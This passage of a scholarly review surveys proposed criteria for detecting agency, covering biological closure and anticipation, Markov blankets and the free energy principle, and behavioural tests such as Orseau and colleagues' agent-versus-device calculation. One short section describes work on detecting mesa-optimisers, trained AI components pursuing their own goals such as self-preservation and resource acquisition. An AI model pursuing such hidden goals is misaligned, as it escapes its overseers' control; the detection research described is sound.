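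They do not present these as stages that every system passes through in order. For example, a machine can pursue a goal without being autonomous, and an autonomous system may restore itself after disturbances without anticipating them. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider the account by Barandiaran and colleagues too permissive because they think it makes adaptive self-stabilisation sufficient for agency. The candle flame partly supports this objection, but a thermostat, which they also mention, already fails two of the three conditions.

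Their measure of closure considers a system's interpreters, meaning the structures that turn signals into effects, such as a receptor that makes a cell change direction. Each interpreter has a weight that reflects how much the system's viability depends on it. The Semantic Closure Index is

(total weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains) / (total weight of all its interpreters),

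where an interpreter counts as working if disrupting it also disrupts the link between sensing and action. Suppose a system has three working interpreters with weights 3, 1 and 1, and that it maintains the first two while an experimenter supplies the third. Its index is (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. A thermostat's index is 0, because people supply everything.

The result depends heavily on where the system's boundary is drawn. If we count the thermostat and the engineer who maintains it as one system, the same index could rise to 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask investigators to state a boundary in advance, record everything that comes from outside it, and repeat the test with other plausible boundaries. They also ask investigators to disrupt each constraint and see whether the system restores it. These precautions should reveal that the higher score comes from including the engineer, but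 investigators can only use the index to test boundaries that someone has already proposed.

One proposal measures anticipation with two numbers. The first is how much knowing a system's internal variables improves predictions of its future viability, beyond what can be predicted from its surroundings and immediate reactions. The second is how much worse the system acts when those variables are disrupted, beyond the effects of general damage. Both are needed because a variable that predicts viability but doesn't affect action might be a side effect, and one that affects action but doesn't improve prediction might be part of ordinary feedback.

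The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that coordinates its behaviour without a nervous system, would be a good test case. Researchers could disrupt the calcium oscillations inside it while leaving the chemical gradients around it in place. If this impaired its adaptive behaviour more than general damage would explain, that would be evidence of anticipation. By contrast, López-Díaz and Gershenson expect little closure or anticipation in polymer vesicles, which are artificial compartments that grow and reproduce. They would conclude that the measures were too permissive if the vesicles scored as strong agents.

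These are predictions rather than results. López-Díaz and Gershenson have tested only their measure of continuing novelty, in earlier work, and they do not regard it as a measure of agency by itself.

### Whether biology needs the concept

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that the concept of agency has no research programme. They criticise the claim that agency is a capacity of all organisms that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no empirical evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experimental research. They think a well-established idea explains the same phenomena better, namely that complex feedback mechanisms at many scales evolve through natural selection.

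They also object that explanations in terms of goals are circular unless there is evidence for the goal besides the outcome. Saying that a bacterium reached the sugar because sugar was its goal explains nothing if the only evidence for the goal is that it reached the sugar. López-Díaz and Gershenson's anticipation test might avoid this problem, because it involves finding an internal variable and then disrupting it. But a physiologist could do the same experiment on a slime mould without using the word "agency". To answer the rest of the criticism, the concept would have to lead to a result that the ordinary study of mechanisms would probably have missed.

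In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks this criticism mistakes agency, a phenomenon, for a rival theory. He compares agency to the melting of ice, which is real even though it arises from the behaviour of water molecules. He agrees that agency has mechanisms and that it evolved. But we can infer from natural selection only that foxes chase hares, not which way a hare will turn or why a hungry fox sometimes stays with its young. Ball hopes that a theory of agency could explain in general how organisms set priorities among such goals. He and his opponents differ mainly over whether the mechanisms in a fox and a bacterium have enough in common to make such a theory worthwhile.

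*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) goes further and holds that biologists lost sight of agency as mechanistic thinking spread from the 17th century on.

*Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes an unsettled debate over agency. DiFrisco told the magazine that agency is a psychological concept, and that nobody can test whether an organism devises its own goals unless it can report its mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replied that agency, as she uses the term, is physical and testable and involves no conscious desire. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that the word is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defends agency but rejects criteria that divide everything into agents and non-agents. If he is right, a detection method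 should return degrees or profiles instead of a yes or no. The essay concludes that biology does not yet have a proper theory of agency.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a theory of biological agency should meet two requirements, causal location and explanatory indispensability. DiFrisco and Gawne mostly attack the idea that agency is indispensable. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make a more modest case for explanations that refer to goals. These can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step explanations, and can suggest hypotheses about how something functions.

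A criterion can help us detect agents even if it doesn't help us explain what they do. Suppose that closure of constraints reliably separated bacteria from flames. We could then use it to search for agents, whether or not calling a bacterium an agent helped explain how it swims. But we would still need a reason to think we had found agency and not just life.

### Which built agents these criteria exclude

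The individuality criterion excludes thermostats, ordinary robots and chess-playing networks because people decide where each begins and ends. The asymmetry criterion excludes far fewer machines. A weathervane fails because the wind simply turns it, but a robot that adjusts its grip on an object probably passes.

Normativity excludes any system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat such systems as models of agency. A chess network is a slightly awkward case while it is learning, because losing changes the network, so failure does affect it. However, the changes only improve its play and do not help keep it running, which is left to the people who maintain the computer.

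Closure of constraints excludes any machine that cannot replace the parts that direct its activity. It might admit a robot that mined its own ore, but only if the robot used the metal to renew itself. A robot that only built copies while its own parts wore out would reproduce but would not maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson add a requirement of anticipation, which excludes controllers that predict well but use a model fixed by a designer. They allow that a non-living system could, in principle, meet all of their requirements for agency.

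These exclusions do not depend on how skilled the system is. A chess network and the lookup table that reproduces its play both fail the individuality and normativity criteria, and a network that planned much further ahead would fail them for the same reasons. Anyone who already considers the network an agent will call this result a false negative, but Jaeger will consider it correct.

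## Criteria based on boundaries and free energy

The criteria taken from organisms require an agent to have a boundary but give no general way to calculate where it is. A Markov blanket might provide one, because it is defined using only probabilities. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have argued that if a system with such a boundary persists, it will look as if it perceives and acts.

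### The blanket of a thermostat

Take a simple model of a thermostat with five variables, each of which has two possible values. The arrows show direct influences.

```
room now ---> sensor ---> controller ---> heater ---> room later
    |                                                     ^
    +-----------------------------------------------------+
```

The controller is inside, the sensor is a sensory variable, the heater is an active variable, and both states of the room are outside. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm now. The sensor reads the room correctly, the controller's state matches the sensor's reading, and the heater responds correctly to the controller's state, each with probability 0.9.

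If we know nothing about the sensor or the heater, the controller's state is good evidence about the room. The controller is in its "cold" state 82% of the time when the room is cold and 18% when the room is warm. Once we know the states of the sensor and heater, learning about the room no longer changes the probabilities for the controller.

| Sensor | Heater | Probability that the controller is "cold" | Probability that the room is cold now |
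|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Cold | Off | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Warm | On | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Warm | Off | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the probability that both are cold is simply 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The sensor and heater therefore form a Markov blanket, which in general has to satisfy

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988. In a network without loops, a variable's blanket consists of the variables that directly influence it, those it directly influences, and any other direct influences on those. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the last group with an example adapted from Pearl, a burglar alarm that responds to both movement and power surges. Movement and surges are independent, but once the alarm has gone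 off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. The alarm is a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes, and knowing the state of a collider can make its causes dependent. The blanket of "movement" therefore includes power surges as well as the alarm.

By this rule, every variable in a network has a blanket. In the same example, a neighbour with tinnitus sometimes phones to report the alarm, and the blanket of his phone call is the alarm and his tinnitus. Having a blanket is therefore very weak evidence of agency, and any argument that infers agency from blankets needs further assumptions.

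### From a blanket to apparent inference

Friston's free energy principle provides such an argument. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, separates its three assumptions, which are the first three steps here:

1. The system has a steady state, so the probability of finding it in a given configuration does not change over time. Configurations typical of the system are probable, and others, such as a fish out of water, are improbable.
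2. A Markov blanket separates the system's inside from its outside.
3. The inside and outside are synchronised. For each state of the blanket there is an average state of the inside and an average state of the outside, and a smooth function relates the two. We can therefore treat the inside as encoding an estimate of the outside, in the form of a probability distribution q.
4. A system that persists tends to return to its typical configurations, which are those with low surprisal, defined as −log p. If the estimate q is accurate, we can also describe this as a tendency to reduce a quantity called variational free energy.

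Let s stand for the state of the inside and the blanket together. The variational free energy is then

F = −log p(s) + D,

where D measures how far q is from the correct distribution over the outside, given s. Since D is never negative, F is never lower than the surprisal. Changes on the inside that reduce F look like perception, because they improve the estimate. Changes in the active variables look like action, because they keep the system in its typical configurations. Active inference is the name for perceiving and acting in this way.

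The thermostat shows why the third assumption is needed. In the two middle rows of the table, the controller is equally likely to be in either state, but the room is probably cold in one case and probably warm in the other. The room's likely state therefore can't be a function of the controller's average state. The network is too simple to refute the free energy principle, since it is not a system that has settled into a steady state, but it shows that a blanket doesn't guarantee synchronisation.

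The mathematics is also disputed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) show in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that different papers define the blanket in ways that are not equivalent. They also give a counterexample to a central lemma in the original argument, though they do not think this rules out the general ideas. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a blanket arises wherever the inside and outside have no direct connection. That assumption comes from networks without loops, whereas an organism and its environment continually influence each other.

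*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies to a related criticism by claiming that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets, in an appropriate sense. It cites work on "soft" blankets, which do not completely seal off the inside and might apply even to a candle flame. If this is right, the principle applies very widely, but having a blanket does not distinguish agents from other large systems.

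### Whether the boundary is in the world or in the model

Much of the interest in blankets as physical boundaries goes back to a simulation Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a thick fluid and affect each other at short range through Newtonian and electrochemical forces. A randomly chosen third of them exert no electrochemical force on the others. After the particles have formed a blob, Friston records which particles affect which others electrochemically. He takes the eight most densely connected as the inside and uses Pearl's rule to find their blanket. Blanket particles influenced by external particles count as sensory, and the rest count as active. In a picture of the result, the blanket surrounds the inside rather like a cell membrane.

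Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the particles are close together and interact only at short range. They point out that the result depends on several of the modeller's choices. Friston stipulates that the inside has eight particles and ignores the Newtonian forces when deciding which particles are connected. A different threshold for counting particles as connected would also produce a very different network. The method therefore doesn't discover an inside that exists independently of these choices.

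Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that researchers confuse a feature of a model with a feature of the world. They compare Pearl's blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help people use the map but do not exist on the ground. "Friston blankets", as they call them, are supposed to be real boundaries between an organism and its surroundings, more like mountains than contour lines. The success of Pearl's blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist. Bruineberg and colleagues think blankets could still help settle where an organism or a mind ends, but only with additional philosophical premises that do not follow from the mathematics.

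Some commentators thought the criticism had not gone far enough. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) doubts that Friston blankets would achieve what their supporters want even if we accepted them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the definition of Friston blankets is so flexible that it blurs the difference between observing a system and intervening on it, and concludes that what counts as a blanket depends on the observer.

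Others defended the principle. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) criticises the distinction between the two kinds of blanket and draws on instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools rather than literal descriptions. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that the distinction is useful but see a continuum between the two readings.

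The most detailed reply is by Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They argue that scientists are not confusing their model with the thing it describes, because that thing itself behaves like a model. When a scientist describes an organism's internal states as tracking its surroundings, the scientist's model of the organism remains distinct from the organism's model of its surroundings.

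This may be a good defence of the principle as a way to model things, but it makes the principle less useful for detecting agents. Ramstead and colleagues hold that every physical thing looks as if it were inferring the causes of what disturbs it. They add that, on one reading, anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense". A stone in the sun would presumably qualify, since its interior warms with its surroundings and someone could treat the interior temperature as an estimate of the recent weather. A soap bubble would too, because the air pressure inside it depends on the pressure outside.

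Yet Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Michael Kirchhoff and others propose that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent. If so, stones and bubbles are rudimentary agents. The blanket condition gives no basis for calling them agents only to a very small degree, since an unusually well-insulated stone would have a better boundary than most animals.

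### A test on self-replicating spots

A stricter test might exclude more systems by measuring whether a visible boundary makes the inside and outside independent, rather than assuming that everything with such a boundary has a blanket. Pearson did this for the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals, a substrate and an activator, spread and react on a surface. The model continually supplies the substrate, which the activator uses to make more of itself. At some settings the activator forms spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die, which makes them good candidates for having a blanket.

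Pearson took about 96,000 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of a simulation. The inside was the average amount of activator in a spot's core, and the outside was the average in a ring around the spot. The proposed blanket was the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge. Pearson measured how much the inside and outside still depended on each other once the blanket was known, which would be 0 for a perfect blanket. The measurement is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

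Without any blanket, the dependence was 0.075 nats. Knowing the flows raised it to 0.130, probably because the flows are a collider, like the burglar alarm. A flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so if the flow is fixed, a change on one side has to come with a change on the other. Using the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the dependence, but only to 0.061.

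A thick boundary worked much better. Pearson conditioned on the flows and on averages from a band around each spot, which had a radius of about 21 pixels, and measured how much the inside depended on what was outside the band.

| Dependence in nats | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

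For the control in the bottom row, Pearson placed disks of the same size where there were no spots. The small negative values are noise in the estimate. A band about as wide as a spot's radius made the inside of the spot independent of what lay beyond the band, but a thinner band did the same for the empty disks. Pearson concludes that this kind of separation belongs to the chemical field as a whole, because chemicals that spread by diffusion affect distant places only through the places in between.

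As a detection method, then, the test would miss the spots if it used a thin boundary and would accept places where there is nothing to find if it used a thick one. But the evidence comes from a single model, and Pearson compared averages at single moments rather than complete states over time. The spots might have a thin blanket that he did not try, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

### Robots and the free energy principle

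The free energy principle could also produce false negatives if it describes only natural agents. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (De Vries, 2023) presents it as a description of persistent natural agents, such as brains, and reports the claim that minimising free energy is all that happens in them. An engineer who wants a robot to work this way has to specify the robot's model of the world, along with any limits on how it draws inferences, and needs a recipe for continually reducing free energy in that model.

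De Vries gives the example of a four-legged robot that has to enter a building and turn off a valve. The engineer describes the behaviour she wants in a probabilistic model, at least by stating which outcomes the robot should prefer. The robot then chooses actions by their expected free energy, which combines how well they serve its goal with how much the robot would learn from them. For example, it might look around an unfamiliar room before walking towards the valve. De Vries describes software, still in development, that should minimise free energy automatically, so the engineer only has to specify the model.

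The engineer could instead train a neural network by trial and error to find and turn off the valve, without giving it an explicit model or any instruction to reduce free energy. A method that looked for the mechanism de Vries describes would probably miss this robot, even if the robot did the job just as well.

A defender of the principle could reply that the second robot also has a boundary and persists, so it will look as if it minimises free energy whatever its program does. On this broad reading, however, the stone also meets the criterion. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) suggests a middle position, in which the principle is not a universal law and the minimising of free energy depends on how the density of blankets varies from place to place.

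### Distance from an ideal agent

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) uses ideas from active inference to measure degrees of agency. Kapelko wants to detect mesa-optimisers, parts of a trained AI system that pursue goals of their own. The paper defines an agent as a continuous representation of accumulated experience that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment.

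Curiosity leads an agent to seek situations that its model predicts badly, so that it can improve the model. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can determine what it will sense later, defined as the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state of the sensors afterwards. An agent with four possible actions has an empowerment of 2 bits if each action reliably leads to a different sensor state, and 0 bits if all four lead to the same one.

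Kapelko's ideal agentic function is

A = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × (other goals),

where the last term covers anything the system does as a mesa-optimiser. To measure a system, one finds a reward function that would produce its behaviour and another that corresponds to A. Both are then put into a standard form that removes differences with no effect on which behaviour is best. The distance between them is the measure, and a smaller distance means more agency.

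Kapelko does not fix the definition's three weights, so two people could measure the same system and disagree. He also says the system minimises A, but agents are supposed to seek more empowerment, so β would have to be negative. He acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". As evidence, he lists six goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, and assigns each to curiosity, empowerment or both. This shows at most that the definition fits some behaviour we already associate with agents.

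The measure could also miss agents with narrow aims. A chess network whose only goal is to win might be far from the ideal, since it would explore or keep its options open only if that helped it win.

### Boundaries that move

In the examples so far, the boundary's position has been known. The thermostat's boundary never changes, and Pearson's program redrew the outline of every spot in each snapshot. Sam Eisenstat has argued that Markov blankets have problems when an agent moves in response to what it perceives.

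Suppose that the variables in a model are the states of fixed places at particular times, and that a blanket is a set of these variables. We can draw a blanket around an agent if we can predict its path. If we can't, Biehl's objection to identifying entities with sets of variables applies to blankets too. For example, suppose a bacterium swims left or right, depending on where the food is. A set that follows the left-hand path misses the bacterium whenever it goes right, and a set that covers both paths always includes places that contain only water.

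A Markov blanket describes how variables depend on each other before we know their values, so watching where the bacterium goes does not help us find its blanket. Once we know every value, no further information can change our estimates, so any set of variables would count as a blanket. We could add a variable that tracks the bacterium wherever it is, but we would need to have identified the bacterium already to define that variable.

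The best reply is that a blanket can consist of quantities calculated from the model's basic variables, not just of the variables themselves. One such quantity is the temperature of the bacterium's membrane, wherever the membrane is. This temperature has a value in every history that contains the bacterium, even though it depends on variables at different places in different histories. We could also know that such quantities form a blanket without knowing where the membrane is in a particular case. At least one defender of Eisenstat's argument accepted this reply and agreed that the argument had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly into the underlying network of causes.

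The reply shows that a moving agent can have a Markov blanket, but not how to find one. We could calculate vastly more quantities from a set of variables than there are variables, and almost all of them are useless. In a network of basic variables, the arrows show what influences what, so we can tell sensory variables from active ones. A calculated quantity may have no clear place among the arrows, so we also lose some information about causes. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) addresses the problem of detecting blankets that change.

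### Searching unlabelled data

Finding agents is harder still when the data is only a table of numbers, with nothing to indicate which of them belong together. One way to search such a table for blankets is as follows:

1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the others into groups whose members carry a lot of information about each other.
3. Test whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leftover dependence.
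4. If the test fails, sort the variables into fewer groups and try again.
5. Label the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal, and count all the others as external.

The allowance in the third step is necessary because real boundaries leak. A completely sealed agent could not learn or cooperate with anyone.

Trials of this procedure have used simulated machines in a shared environment, each a simple controller with a few internal states. Given enough data, the procedure can sort the machines' variables usefully, but it wrongly merges machines that share resources or otherwise interact, because they are no longer independent. It also merges machines that always behave identically, so it would count a row of separate solar panels as a single agent if they all responded to the sun in the same way. It mislabels variables that rarely change, and the controllers in the trials needed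 adjusting to avoid this.

Animals compete, cooperate and share food, so the first mistake would be a serious problem in a real ecosystem. The search could also go wrong if the data left out a common cause of several variables. The simulated machines are similar to thermostats, so even a perfect result would show only that the method can find controllers.

*Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* (Muppidi, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, takes an approach that does not require a blanket. The thesis begins with a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangular box. Most viewers see the moving shapes as agents with intentions and the walls of the box as objects. Muppidi wanted a neural network to learn this distinction from video pixels, without labels for the agents.

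His key assumption is that physical objects follow fixed laws, whereas agents choose actions that we cannot see directly. The network divides each frame into entities and tries to infer which hidden actions would best explain how they change by the next frame. It does this by optimising a bound of the same general kind as variational free energy. But the observer's program draws these inferences, so the method does not show whether the entities draw any themselves.

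Muppidi tested the network on three video games, one with a single agent moving through a grid, one with two agents cooperating and one with three competing. It predicted the agents' actions and goals better than the methods he compared it with, by up to 33% when he changed the agents or their surroundings. When he removed an obstacle, the network correctly predicted that an agent would take the newly available direct path to its goal, as infants also expect. Adding the same objective to the training of game-playing systems made their learning 21.8% more efficient and improved their final performance by 7.6%.

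These results are good evidence that hidden actions help to predict what agents do. They are weaker evidence that the method can tell agents from everything else, because the games' programmers had already decided which figures were agents. Outside such games, hidden causes are common. A leaf blown by unpredictable gusts moves in ways that its last position does not explain, so the network might infer that the leaf had chosen to turn. The method could also miss an agent that always did the same thing in the same situation, since a fixed law would predict its behaviour just as well.

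## Criteria based on behaviour

We can predict what a cat stalking a bird will do without finding a Markov blanket. We suppose that the cat wants the bird and expect it to creep closer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and it suggests a criterion based only on behaviour, under which a system is an agent if its goals explain what it does better than anything else would.

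### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, we take the intentional stance all the time because it gives the right predictions and the other stances would not work as well.

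This success leaves open whether the system really has beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views. On one, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside her, like whether she has a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, more like whether she has style.

Dennett argues that beliefs can be seen only from the intentional stance, but that they are objective and don't exist just for observers as limited as ourselves. In a thought experiment from *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the Dow Jones average days ahead by tracking subatomic particles. They don't need to mention our beliefs, but he thinks they would still be missing something. For example, a broker can place the same order by phone or by letter. The particles move quite differently in the two cases, and only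 the intentional stance shows what the cases have in common.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. We describe a system as a device by stating a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by stating a goal that it pursues. We can describe anything in both ways, so we ask which description works better.

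Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the criterion. A falling stone follows a curve that Newton's laws predict, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, turn on the heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the target". AlphaGo's policy network can choose good moves in the board game Go without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this criterion, a purely reactive system can be a clear case of an agent, and so can a lookup table that makes the same moves.

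The calculation uses two averages. M_d is the probability that a device would have produced the system's outputs, given its inputs, averaged over many possible devices. M_g is the same probability averaged over many possible agents. If we start by considering a device and an agent equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | data) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, so there are about 3 × 10^14 possible rules. An agent knows the map and has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. It usually makes a best move towards that balloon but sometimes makes another. The calculation averages over the four balloons and over possible error rates.

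Repetition favours the device description. The device average gives each move a probability of 1/4 when the triangle first encounters a combination. If the triangle has already encountered that combination k times and made the same move each time, the probability of that move rises to (k + 1)/(k + 4).

An efficient path favours the agent description. Suppose the triangle reaches a balloon in 20 steps, with only one best move at each step. Averaging over error rates gives this path a probability of 1/21. Since each balloon is the goal with probability 1/4, M_g is at least 1/84. If each move were chosen at random, the path would have a probability of 1/4^20, or about one in a trillion.

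Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d for the device and −ln M_g for the agent. A lower value means a better fit, and a difference of x between the two corresponds to odds of e^x to 1 in favour of the hypothesis with the lower value.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
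| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads straight for the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon is an agent, and about 300 million to 1 that the circling triangle is a device. These results match what most people would say. The fourth row is also encouraging because it shows that something can be quite inefficient and still count as an agent.

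The method gives the random triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, but this is not good evidence that the triangle follows a rule. Assigning every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description. Because the method allows only these two descriptions, one of them can get a high probability even though both fit poorly.

The wall-following run has a similar problem. The triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues think it stops looking like an agent once we notice that it just turns right whenever it meets a wall. They may be right, but their agents can only have balloons as goals, so the score of 45.55 doesn't measure how well a goal of avoiding walls would explain the run.

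### An agent that changes its mind

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored this run with two sets of agents.

| Description | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.14 |
| Device | 64.49 |
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.30 |

The odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but about 700 trillion to 1 that it is an agent if they may switch goals. Both calculations use the same movements, so the results differ because of which agents the method considers.

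Allowing agents to switch goals is reasonable, since people often change their goals partway through a task. Another option is to average over both agents that switch and agents that don't, which avoids having to choose between them. The agents that switch explain this run so much better that they would determine the result. But this only works for kinds of agent that someone has thought of. If the triangle's goal were to stay equally far from two balloons, the method would probably classify it as a device, and more observations of the same kind would strengthen that mistaken conclusion.

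Each switch of goal carries a penalty, so allowing agents to switch does not make everything count as an agent. The probability of switching at step t is 1/(t + 1), so at step 30 a switch to a particular one of the four goals adds roughly ln 31 + ln 4, or about 4.8, to the score. Guessing a single move adds only ln 4, or about 1.4. An agent that changed its goal at every step would therefore score worse than random guessing. The method can recognise an agent that changes its goal occasionally, but perhaps not one that changes it often, such as a toddler.

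The choice of devices also matters. The devices in these experiments react only to their last move and the cell ahead, while the agents know the whole map. Giving a device a separate rule for each square would not help much on a single trip, because most squares would be new. But after a hundred identical trips, the list of rules would predict the next trip about as well as a goal would. If someone then moved the balloon, the agent description would again be the better predictor, since it would predict a new route and the list would not. Testing a system in only one setting may therefore miss the best evidence that it has a goal.

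### Including every agent and every device

Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device, which might solve these problems. They give each device a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. Simpler devices count for more, but none has a weight of zero.

However, one of these programs is an interpreter, which takes the description of any agent and computes what that agent would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, we can redescribe every agent as a device by adding about c bits to its description. M_g can then never be more than about 2^c times M_d. With a 20-bit interpreter, the odds in favour of an agent could not exceed about a million to 1, however long we watched. The interpreter's length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, it might be only 3 bits long, which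 would limit the odds to 8 to 1.

Conversely, if goals can be anything a computer can calculate, then for any deterministic device there is an agent whose only goal is to do exactly what that device does. As the two averages become more general, we can learn less from the difference between them.

A possible remedy is to give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A device that imitates an agent then gets less weight, because it has to spend time doing the agent's planning. But the method doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting each bit in a goal's description twice, though they don't show that this is the right amount.

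### How behaviour leaves goals open

Even if we know that a system is an agent, we may not be able to infer what it wants from its behaviour. Someone who loses a game of chess may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem remains even if we know exactly what a person would do in every situation.

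They represent a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Many different pairs produce the same policy. Three of them are very simple:

| How the person plans | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Follows this policy, whatever the reward function | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the most immediate reward | To do exactly what this policy does |
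| Always takes the action with the least immediate reward | To avoid exactly what this policy does |

We can't identify the correct planner and reward function by choosing the simplest pair that fits, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. A short program can work out the policy from any planner and reward function, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table are hardly more complicated than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function in the correct pair, the new pair fits just as well and is about equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants to win or to lose.

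Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is probably much more complicated than these three, because it has to include all of a person's biases. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair had the shortest description.

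People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues make such assumptions when they consider only agents that pursue one of four balloons and plan well apart from random errors.

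The result also means that, without further assumptions, we can't tell from behaviour whether a system has any goals. The first pair in the table describes someone who has no goals and simply follows a rule, which Orseau and colleagues call a device.

### Every system fits some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist describes an imaginary environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and a success event that it supposedly wants to happen at least once. The description is permissible if no other policy would make success more likely in the imaginary environment, whatever the system's real surroundings are.

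Every system has a permissible description of this kind. We can always say, for example, that it believes success is impossible whatever it does, in which case its actual behaviour is as good as any other. A stricter test would require a description for which the system's policy is the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that exactly the deterministic systems pass:

1. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is the best possible, then so is each policy in it, so the mixture can't be the only best one.
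2. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from that policy permanently destroys all chance of success. The policy is then the only best one.

Requiring an agent's behaviour to be completely predictable seems to put the dividing line in the wrong place. A broken thermostat that gives the same output whatever happens would count as an agent, and a cat that was even slightly unpredictable would not.

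McGregor and colleagues prove that for any optimal policy, a system can be assigned beliefs that update by a version of Bayes' rule. Checking whether a system's supposed beliefs change sensibly with new information therefore does not exclude broken thermostats. The update is unusual only in that the system has to assume that it has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has already succeeded and entered a room where pressing button A would bring a second success. Otherwise, it is in an identical-looking room where it needs to press button B. Since only one success counts, it should press B. An observer who thought that it wanted as many successes as possible would take this for a mistake.

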